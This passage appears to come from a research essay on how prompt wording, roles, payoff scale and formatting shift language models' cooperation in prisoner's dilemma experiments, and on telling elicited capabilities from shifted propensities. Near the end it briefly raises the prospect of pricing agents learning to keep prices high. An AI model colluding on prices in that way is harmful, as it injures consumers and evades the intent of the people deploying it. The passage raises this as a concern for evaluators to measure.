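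"Play like a pro" comes closest to a neutral sentence. It had little effect on Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5. For each of them, the number of cooperative answers changed by at most nine out of 50 in any situation. But Claude's cooperation after exploiting its partner fell from all 50 answers to 5, and Llama stopped cooperating whenever either player had defected.

In the earlier experiment, Llama made the same switch when the prompt stated a stopping probability of 0.01. It gave exactly the same answers with "Play like a pro", "Think about winning" and "Maximize your own number of points", so the switch probably had little to do with the length of the game.

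The results for GPT-5 and Gemini hold up better. As the stopping probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5, GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting its partner fell from 43 to 9, while "Play like a pro" lowered it only from 27 to 18. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell by more than half with the same increase in stopping probability but barely changed with "Play like a pro". Varying the number is also a good control because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

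A sentence about continuation can also lower cooperation. Pal and colleagues note that in Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt included a termination probability, even a very small one. A small chance of ending means a long expected game, so GPT-4 may have reacted more to the mention of an ending than to its probability. GPT-4o did not react this way in Pal and colleagues' own tests.

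### Personality prompts

Describing the model's character can also change its play. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 a one-sentence role before a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The selfish roles included a shrewd businessperson, and the altruistic roles included a selfless philanthropist. Against a mixture of programmed partners, the models cooperated in 67 per cent of rounds with altruistic roles, 62 per cent with cooperative roles, 56 per cent with control prompts, 41 per cent with selfish roles and 34 per cent with competitive roles.

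The design would also work well for studies of long-horizon framing. The researchers used three wordings for each type of role and combined each wording with thirty random mixtures of surface details, such as capitalization, option names and option order. Their statistical model can therefore compare the effect of a role with the variation between prompts that assign the same type of role.

That variation was large. A prompt one standard deviation more favourable to cooperation than average had about 2.7 times the average odds of a cooperative choice, enough to raise a cooperation rate from 50 per cent to 73 per cent. A competitive role had a smaller effect, dividing the odds by about 2.3 relative to the control prompts for the baseline combination of model version and partner. If the researchers had tested only one prompt of each type, surface details could easily have hidden or reversed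 this difference. The averages are more reliable because each is based on ninety prompts.

Newer models don't always follow a stated personality. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), prompts told each agent that it was cooperative or selfish, and some also let agents exchange messages. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, two copies of GPT-4o told they were selfish cooperated in at most 14 per cent of choices. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 told the same thing cooperated in more than 54 per cent whenever their messages consisted of numbers, but in only 33 per cent when they could write in English.

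In ten-round games, pairs of DeepSeek agents labelled "selfish" that saw numerical messages still cooperated at least 88 per cent of the time in the last round. The prompt included the number of rounds and the rule that only the final round's penalty would count. Cooperating in that round could only hurt a self-interested agent, so neither the label nor the known ending had the expected effect.

### Stakes and language

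Rescaling the payoffs can also change cooperation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied every payoff by a single factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Like converting pounds to pence, this leaves every comparison between strategies the same, so a player concerned only with the payoffs should not change its behaviour.

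Cooperation varied with scale in all five models. The gap between the scales with the most and least cooperation was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Qwen3 235B, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 64 for Grok 4.20. Some models became more cooperative at larger scales and others less, so much of the effect cancels out in an average over all five.

The scale also changed how models responded to their personalities. The table shows cooperation with the instruction "You are cooperative" minus cooperation with "You are selfish", in percentage points:

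| Model | No payoff above 1 | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With the smallest payoffs, every model cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok also did so with the larger payoffs. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the way models represent small numbers, but their data can't distinguish between these causes.

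Another possibility is that some models mistook the penalties for rewards. Two players who both chose Option A received penalties of 6 each, and two who both chose Option B received 2 each. If they chose differently, the player who chose A received 0 and the player who chose B received 10. Since lower penalties are better, B is the cooperative option. If the numbers are read as rewards, they form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma (10 > 6 > 2 > 0) in which A is the cooperative option. A model that read them this way and tried to cooperate would choose A, which counts as defection in the study. The researchers checked that the recorded penalties matched the players' choices, but this doesn't show that the models understood them.

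The study also used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The most cooperative language differed by model, and within each model the effect of the payoff scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The translations were not fully equivalent, because the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward. That mismatch can't explain most of Qwen's reversal. Qwen's overall gap was 91 points, so even if the gap had been the full 100 points in Chinese and Arabic, it would still have averaged 85 in the other three languages.

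### The name of the game

People's cooperation also depends on words that leave the payoffs unchanged. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. The name affected cooperation both in the first round and overall, and did so far more than people asked to predict the players' behaviour had expected. These people also used the players' reputations to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

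A game's name can affect the choices of even a player who cares only about points. Someone who hears "Community Game" may expect the partner to cooperate, and in a repeated game that expectation can make cooperation the better plan. A language model could reason the same way if it assumes its partner has read the same prompt. A player who cooperates more because of the name is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, but may not have considered how long the game will last.

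Language models can respond to context just as strongly. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4 almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma presented as a chat between friends. It almost never cooperated when the same game was presented as a meeting between company heads, a talk between environmental negotiators or a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion.

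People in the human study misjudged how much a name would affect others, so researchers designing prompts can hardly rely on intuition to decide which sentences are neutral for a language model.

### How much formatting alone can change

Some recent experiments measure how far cooperation moves when the content of a prompt stays nearly the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had copies of the same model play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, thirty games per condition. They varied the format of a personality description, the wording of the game and the layout of the record of past rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points:

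| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the personality | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Each of these figures is the largest of several comparisons, so it somewhat overstates the effect of a typical change and would be above zero by chance alone. Changing the layout of the record made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2.

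GPT-5.2's cooperation changed most between two descriptions of the model's personality. It cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the description was a short paragraph and in 23.0 per cent when it was a bullet list. Both versions told the model to maximise its "long-term payoff", so this long-horizon wording did not by itself ensure cooperation. The versions also differed in content. The list was shorter and gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may have made competition more prominent.

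The effect was smaller, averaging 27 points, when GPT-5.2 faced four programmed opponents. When two copies play each other, the format affects both players, and each then reacts to the other's changed behaviour. The amount of noise therefore depends on the opponent as well as the model. Jung and colleagues' reminder, also tested against programmed opponents, raised Qwen's Δreg by 0.27. The measures and models differ, but the comparison shows that a change in format can have as large an effect as an explicit reminder about the total score.

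Even text that tells a model nothing about the game can change how much it cooperates. In Buscemi and colleagues' single-round prisoner's dilemma, two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated in 59 per cent of choices when a program inserted random numbers as their messages, compared with 95 per cent in the other conditions. A model might reasonably distrust a partner that sends nonsense, so this test isn't quite the same as adding a neutral sentence to the instructions.

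Other surface changes have had little effect. Gao and Raffo labelled the actions blue and yellow and still found that several small models cooperated more than people did. GPT-4 also played much the same way when Akata and colleagues renamed the actions or replaced points with dollars or coins.

No single noise level therefore applies to every study. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of game, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that one format change moved cooperation by 76 points in one model and 1 point in another. They argue that a scientific claim should be no stronger than the checks on whether the result depends on such choices. For a claim about the horizon, researchers need to run those checks with the same model, game and opponents.

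### Three controls for a horizon effect

The first control is a neutral sentence of the same length, placed where the horizon sentence would go. For the SODE reminder, it might be "The order in which the options appear may not necessarily match the order of their names." This keeps the reminder's cautious tone and some of its wording but gives no advice about the game. Because "Play like a pro" changed the behavior of two of five models, using several neutral sentences would be safer.

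The second is a cooperative sentence that doesn't mention the future, such as "Think about fair outcomes". If it produces the same behaviour as the horizon sentence, the horizon sentence may be working only as a hint to cooperate. A single round with a stranger should help to test this, because a model that cooperates to gain later rewards should stop cooperating, while one that is following a hint to be fair may continue.

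Researchers also need several paraphrases of each sentence. Fifty answers to the same prompt show how a model responds to that wording, but they reveal nothing about the next one. Suppose that average cooperation varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five horizon sentences and five neutral ones, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

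√(10²/5 + 10²/5) ≈ 6.3 points,

even if the researchers collect unlimited answers to each sentence. The difference would have to be about 15 points to pass the usual test of significance. With twenty sentences of each kind, about 6 points would be enough. By this standard, a study needs many wordings to detect a horizon effect of only a few points, however many games it runs with each.

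## What a framing effect shows about capability

A horizon sentence can pass all three controls and still leave open what the model lacked before it read the sentence. Jung and colleagues offer an answer for Qwen3-8B. They write that its failure to keep up cooperation was "not necessarily a lack of capability", and that the reminder unlocked something the model could already do. Their argument has four steps:

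1. Without the reminder, the model defected when cooperation would have earned more.
2. With the reminder it cooperated, although the payoffs and rules were the same.
3. One sentence is too short to teach a model how to cooperate, so the ability was already there.
4. The sentence was about the total score, so the model had been neglecting later rounds.

If the model has the ability, people deploying it may only need a better prompt. Otherwise, they need to train it or use a different model.

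### What counts as having an ability

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, and a propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. Elicitation means changing the prompt or the setting so that the model uses a capability it already has. According to Jung and colleagues, the reminder elicited a capability. It may instead have shifted a propensity, so that Qwen cooperated more without being any better at working out when cooperation is to its advantage.

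*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). Infants drop their toys as though they didn't expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They evidently know that unsupported things fall, but poor motor control hides this when they play. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

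In both cases the researchers removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question. Signing avoids the limits of a chimpanzee's throat without supplying any grammar. It is less clear that the reminder leaves the ability itself unaided. If the ability is carrying out a long-run calculation on request, mentioning the total score is a fair way to request it. But if the ability includes recognising that a repeated game calls for such a calculation, the reminder supplies part of the ability being tested. A user who leaves a model to deal with the same partner for months needs it to recognise this unprompted.

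Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. More of a capability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious player and a reckless one both choose badly. Their formula for the chance of success is

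P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and A scales the peak to 1. When no amount of the propensity is too much, u is infinite and the last factor equals 1, which leaves the standard curve for a capability.

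Readiness to cooperate is a propensity in this sense. A model can lose points by cooperating too little with a generous partner or too much with one who always cooperates. A reminder that only makes the model readier to cooperate should therefore help against some opponents and hurt against others. A reminder that elicits better planning should help wherever the model had planned badly, even if that means cooperating less.

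### How well each step holds up

Qwen only partly failed without the reminder. Its regime discrimination was already +0.53, higher than that of human players, so it hardly needed the reminder to reciprocate. But it did not cooperate steadily with generous partners, which is a narrower failure than the word "capability" suggests.

The reminder did not change the game, but without a neutral control sentence, there is no way to tell whether its meaning caused the rise to +0.80.

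The argument depends mostly on inferring an existing ability from the effect of a short sentence, and that inference has considerable support. The reminder is 27 words long, mentions neither cooperation nor the partner, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It doesn't explain how to treat a generous partner differently from an extortionate one, yet Qwen's cooperation rose with the generous programs and still collapsed with the extortioners. Jung and colleagues also wrote the reminder to correct a specific mistake, the one-round calculation in Qwen's written reasoning, which makes its effect better evidence than that of a helpful sentence found by trial and error.

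Kang's results for a larger model, Qwen 3.5-27B, lend some support. In all five games Kang tested, the planning agents kept to a cooperative strategy late in the game at least 99.5 per cent of the time, while the simpler agents built on the same model never did. So the model could name an opponent's likely strategy well enough to support long-run cooperation. But a separate program simulated the later rounds and picked the plan, and the reminder is supposed to get the model to do this itself.

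The main weakness of this step is that the game has only two moves, so an argument against one is an argument for the other. A sentence can give away a lot in such a game. In fact, a change in first moves alone could produce Qwen's results. Take a player that cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the previous round, and suppose that it opens with cooperation in a share f of its games. After a cooperative opening, it and a generous program cooperate for all 30 rounds. An extortioner defects in the first round, so the player cooperates once and never again. After opening with defection, it never cooperates with anyone. Its regime discrimination is therefore

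Δreg = f × (1 − 1/30) ≈ 0.97f.

Opening with cooperation in 55 per cent of games gives a score of +0.53, the same as Qwen's without the reminder. Opening with cooperation in 83 per cent gives +0.80, the same as Qwen's with the reminder. The drop after betrayal is +1 in both cases, close to Qwen's +0.93 without the reminder and +0.91 with it.

Qwen is unlikely to be exactly this player, but the example still considerably weakens the argument from selectivity. The player's rule for answering its partner never changes, and the difference between generous and extortionate games comes from the programs' opening moves. A hint to cooperate could change Qwen's first moves without any planning. Comparing first-round cooperation rates with and without the reminder would show how much of the rise came from changes in first moves.

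The last step, inferring the cause of the change from the topic of the sentence, is the weakest. A sentence about the total score can raise cooperation for reasons unrelated to the total score.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The reminder may lead the model to plan for the long run, as Jung and colleagues believe. The model would then compare whole plans for the remaining rounds and choose the one that earns the most.

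The framing may instead cue a norm of reciprocity. People often contrast quick gains with the whole game when they talk about trust, and the model may respond to this wording by returning cooperation for cooperation without calculating what this earns.

A third possibility is that the model complies with a hint about the answer the researchers want. Experimental economists worry about this in human studies and call it an experimenter demand effect. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) applies principles for human experiments, drawn from two textbooks and a methods article, to language models, and one of them is to minimise such effects. Models may be especially prone to them because their training data include descriptions of the famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) discusses the Asch conformity experiment, in which actors give the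 same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. A model that conforms may only have recognised the study and produced the behaviour expected of a subject. In the paper's tests, adding a one-sentence persona removed, weakened or reversed a psychological effect, depending on the effect. The paper treats these changes as results of a specific instruction, not as evidence of a simulated trait. The same caution applies to reminding a model that a prisoner's dilemma will continue, because that game is at least as famous as Asch's experiment.

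Finally, any added text might shift the output, whatever it means.

These explanations predict different behaviour when some of the opponents are ones a planner should exploit. The table shows the cooperation rate each predicts if the reminder works fully. A player who knows the opponent's rule and maximises its own total represents planning, tit-for-tat represents the norm of reciprocity, and a player who always cooperates represents the simplest reading of the hint. The first four rows cover games with a known length of 30 rounds.

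| Opponent | Planning | Norm of reciprocity | Hint to cooperate | Any added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong generosity | 97% | 100% | 100% | Same as with a neutral sentence |
| Strong extortion | 97% | 7% | 100% | Same as with a neutral sentence |
| Always cooperates | 0% | 100% | 100% | Same as with a neutral sentence |
| Moves at random | 0% | 52% | 100% | Same as with a neutral sentence |
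| Grim trigger, δ = 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Same as with a neutral sentence |

The planner cooperates in every round but the last, which is 29 rounds out of 30, or 97 per cent. Against an opponent who always cooperates, defecting every round earns 150 points and cooperating every round earns 90. A random opponent cooperates half the time, so defecting earns 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, or 90 against 45 over the game. Against grim trigger at δ = 0.25, the expected total is 5.3 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. Tit-for-tat cooperates with a random opponent in the first round and in about half of the others.

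A long-run planner should therefore defect in the last three rows, so a reminder that raises cooperation there is not eliciting planning. The absence of a rise there doesn't show planning either, because a model that looks only one round ahead also defects in those rows. To provide evidence of planning, the reminder must raise cooperation where cooperating increases the long-run payoff and not raise it where it doesn't.

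Qwen's results with the reminder cover only the first two rows. They are evidence against the reminder working as a plain hint to cooperate, because Qwen still stopped cooperating with extortioners. They fit the norm of reciprocity well, and they also fit planning if Qwen didn't know that the extortioners would have rewarded steady cooperation.

A model might also take the hint to be "reciprocate". It would then play just like a model that follows the norm, and no choice of opponent could distinguish the two, but changing what the researchers appear to want might. If the prompt added that the researchers expected most good players to defect, a model trying to give the answer they want should no longer show the extra cooperation.

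Testing models against more opponents is practical, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* already includes an unconditional cooperator and a random player among its thirteen fixed strategies. Reverse tit-for-tat, also among the thirteen, would distinguish the explanations even more clearly. It defects first and then does the opposite of the other player's last move. Over ten rounds with the usual payoffs, always defecting earns 46 points against it, tit-for-tat earns 19 and always cooperating earns nothing.

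Changing partners between rounds is another way to check whether models cooperate because they plan ahead. In Gao and Raffo's comparison, most models cooperated about as much with changing partners as with fixed ones, or more, so long-run planning is a poor explanation of their cooperation. It would also be a poor explanation of a reminder's effect if the reminder raised cooperation equally in both conditions.

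### The trouble with an unknown opponent

The table assumes that the planner knows its opponent's rule, and this matters most for the unconditional cooperator. As long as both sides cooperate, such an opponent looks exactly like grim trigger. Suppose a player believes with probability q that it faces an unconditional cooperator and otherwise grim trigger, and r known rounds remain after the present one. Defecting from now on earns

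5 + r(5q + 1 − q) = 5 + r(1 + 4q).

Cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 3r + 5. Defecting now is better only if 1 + 4q is more than 3, so q must be more than one half. A planner who thinks grim trigger is the likelier opponent should therefore keep cooperating, and doing so is not a failure of planning.

Some models do work out what kind of opponent they are exploiting. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube describe a game in which their 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. In round 14, its written reasoning went back and forth over the record before concluding that the opponent cooperated regardless of what the model did. The model's probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences. Across 250 games with five kinds of opponent, the model's belief about the opponent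 generally settled before its choice did.

Against a random opponent, the same model gave defection, the best move, an average probability of 0.87, even though by the end of its reasoning it identified the opponent correctly only 26 per cent of the time. It preferred to defect when unsure. So even without a reminder, the model can choose well in two of the rows where planning requires defection, although its prompt did ask about its long-run interest. A reminder that made it more cooperative in those games would lower its score.

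### Telling the player whom it faces

Duffy and colleagues faced the same difficulty with people and removed it by telling them that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on the computer's rule and the meaning of the continuation probability. During play, the screen showed what the computer would do in the current round. When the opponent's rule is known, there is a single best plan, and few people have much reason to be kind or fair to a program, so participants only have to weigh points now against points later.

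Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the best plan is to cooperate throughout in eight of the games and defect throughout in the other sixteen. The researchers chose the values so that always cooperating and always defecting have the same expected payoff, and cooperating in half the games doesn't match the best plan either. The researchers preferred grim trigger to tit-for-tat because cooperating after one's own defection is always a mistake against grim trigger, whereas tit-for-tat might reward it.

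Only two of 100 students and one of 149 online workers made all 48 choices correctly. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at 0.7, so they responded to the game's expected length. But more than half of them cooperated at 0.4, where defection earns more, and 52 per cent cooperated at least once after triggering the computer's permanent defection. These results help guard against what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), following other researchers, calls anthropocentric bias, which includes holding models to standards that people would not meet. A model that responds to δ as the students did has shown some grasp of the problem, even if it falls well short of the best plan.

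For a language model, the prompt would state the computer's rule and the value of δ. The model would play with no added sentence, with the reminder and with neutral sentences. The test would compare the reminder's effect above the threshold with its effect below it. Suppose that cooperation rises from 50 to 90 per cent at δ = 0.7 and from 10 to 12 per cent at δ = 0.25. The difference between the effects is 38 percentage points, which fits planning well. If cooperation at δ = 0.25 rises from 10 to 50 per cent instead, the difference is zero, and the model has become more cooperative without getting better at distinguishing when cooperation is worthwhile.

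A model could still pass by cooperating whenever the stated number is high. Changing the payoffs guards against this. With 3 points each for mutual cooperation, the threshold is 0.5, and δ = 0.25 calls for defection. With 4.2 points, the threshold is

(5 − 4.2)/(5 − 1) = 0.2,

and the same δ calls for cooperation. A model that calculates should switch, and one that reacts only to the number should not.

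This design tests only the calculation. A model that passes might still fail in SODE, where it has to infer the opponent's rule from the record. This is a real possibility, because the DeepSeek model often mistook tit-for-tat for a player who always defects. Running the same games with the rule hidden would show how much of a failure comes from misjudging the opponent.

### When the sentence changes nothing

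Llama's scores barely moved with the reminder, but this does not show that Llama lacks the ability that Qwen has. Llama may not have connected the advice with its choice, for example, or it may have needed more room to work out the consequences than its short answer format allowed. In Firestone's terms, that format is a constraint on performance that Qwen did not have.

The required answer format can completely hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of testing whether a base model, trained only to continue text, can track someone's false belief. The model may be unable to answer in the required form but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Researchers could look for something similar in Llama by comparing the probabilities of the two moves with and without the reminder, even when the chosen move stays the same.

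Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, put the general problem briefly: judged by behaviour, "a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one". A null result does carry some information, and a small calculation shows how little. Suppose that Llama is as likely as not to have the ability, and that a reminder of this kind would reveal it in 30 per cent of the models that have it. After one failure, the probability that Llama has the ability is

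(0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a capability, and that a given method would reveal it 30 per cent of the time if it does. One failure lowers the chance that the model has the capability only to 41 per cent, while five failures with unrelated methods, each as likely to succeed, lower it to about 14 per cent. The failure to find grammar in the chimpanzee Nim was persuasive because researchers had got around the most obvious obstacle, chimpanzees' inability to speak, by teaching him sign language for years.

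### What fine-tuning can add

Further training can bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed, but it can also teach a new one. Donoway and colleagues try to tell these apart by measuring how much a model has to absorb from the training data. On the first pass through the data, they record the model's prediction error on each example before the model learns from it. They add up these errors and subtract the error that the finished model would make on the same number of new examples:

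EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓ is the error on each training example, L is the finished model's average error on new examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 decisions between two moves. At first it guesses, with an error of 1 bit per decision, and by the end its error is 0.1 bits. If the error drops after 20 examples, the EDL is 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits, which is how much the model has absorbed from training. If the error drops only after 800, the EDL is 720 bits. We would expect the low figure if the model nearly had the ability before training, while the high figure suggests that training taught it.

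The measure is harder to interpret when the model sees only a few examples, because those may be enough to teach it a simple new rule, and some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format.

Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on forward-looking passages raised its cooperation in four games. Liu and colleagues present the experiment as a test of causes, not as a remedy. In their games with eighty visible rounds, models whose cooperation survived scored 0.504 on a word-count measure of forward-looking reasoning, while models whose cooperation fell scored 0.340. This correlation can't establish that the reasoning sustained the cooperation, so they used fine-tuning to change the reasoning and measured the effect on cooperation.

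Almost all the training passages ended in cooperation, so even very fast learning would not show that Mistral could already plan before the training. Better training data would include cases in which looking ahead favours defection, such as those with a low δ or a partner who cooperates unconditionally. Transfer to new games would then be a demanding test, as long as those games also required cooperation in some cases and defection in others, because a habit of cooperating would fail when defection was required.

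Liu and colleagues found in CoopShift that ordinary post-training already makes models use the payoffs more. In 200-round public goods games with forty visible rounds, pretrained models contributed 57 to 60 per cent of the time, whether each contributed point returned 0.8 or 0.4 points to every player. In the post-trained versions, contributions fell from 42 to 31 per cent as the return dropped. That is a sensible response to a lower return, but it is not yet evidence of planning, because with a 99 per cent chance of another round, cooperation could be an equilibrium at all of these returns. A test of planning would need payoffs that cross the point at which the best long-run choice changes.

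### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator who tests a reminder should publish cooperation rates with and without it, because they answer different questions:

| Question about deployment | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|
| What will the model do in the product as it stands? | Cooperation with the product's own prompt, listed separately for each kind of partner |
| Will adding a reminder help? | The reminder's effect minus the effect of neutral sentences, averaged over several paraphrases |
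| How far could the behaviour drift if someone rewords the prompt? | The lowest and highest rates over a range of ordinary wordings |
| Could the model do this if someone set out to make it? | The best result from any prompt, planning program or fine-tuning |

Qwen's score of +0.53 is the answer to the first question for a product that uses SODE's standard prompt and has similar partners. Its +0.80 score comes from one wording of one reminder, so it doesn't establish a range or an upper limit. For Llama, one reminder, with a short explanation before the move, had no clear effect.

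Reporting separate cooperation rates for each kind of partner is worth the extra space, because a difference such as Δreg can rise when the model cooperates more with generous partners or when it cooperates less with extortionate ones. Someone choosing a negotiating agent may care a good deal which of these caused the rise.

The best-scoring of many wordings needs a second test with fresh games. If twenty wordings work equally well and each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best one will look about 9 points better than the average by luck alone. Even after a second test, the best result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since someone may find a better method later.

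This last figure matters most when the behaviour is unwelcome. A regulator who asks whether pricing agents could learn to keep prices high gets little reassurance from how they behave with one ordinary prompt. A company that wants an agent to share work reliably should look instead at the ordinary prompt and the lowest rate across wordings, because its users won't all include the sentence that worked best. The two kinds of figure are also more useful together, since capabilities and propensities combined predicted performance better than either did alone in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' tests.

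The evaluator should also say what system produced each result. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, the planning agents' 99.5 per cent came from a model combined with a simulation program, and a report that left out the program would credit the model with planning that the program did. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, the same combination kept to the cooperative path in only 72.7 per cent of late rounds. A buyer whose agents will also have to learn the payoffs needs that lower figure.
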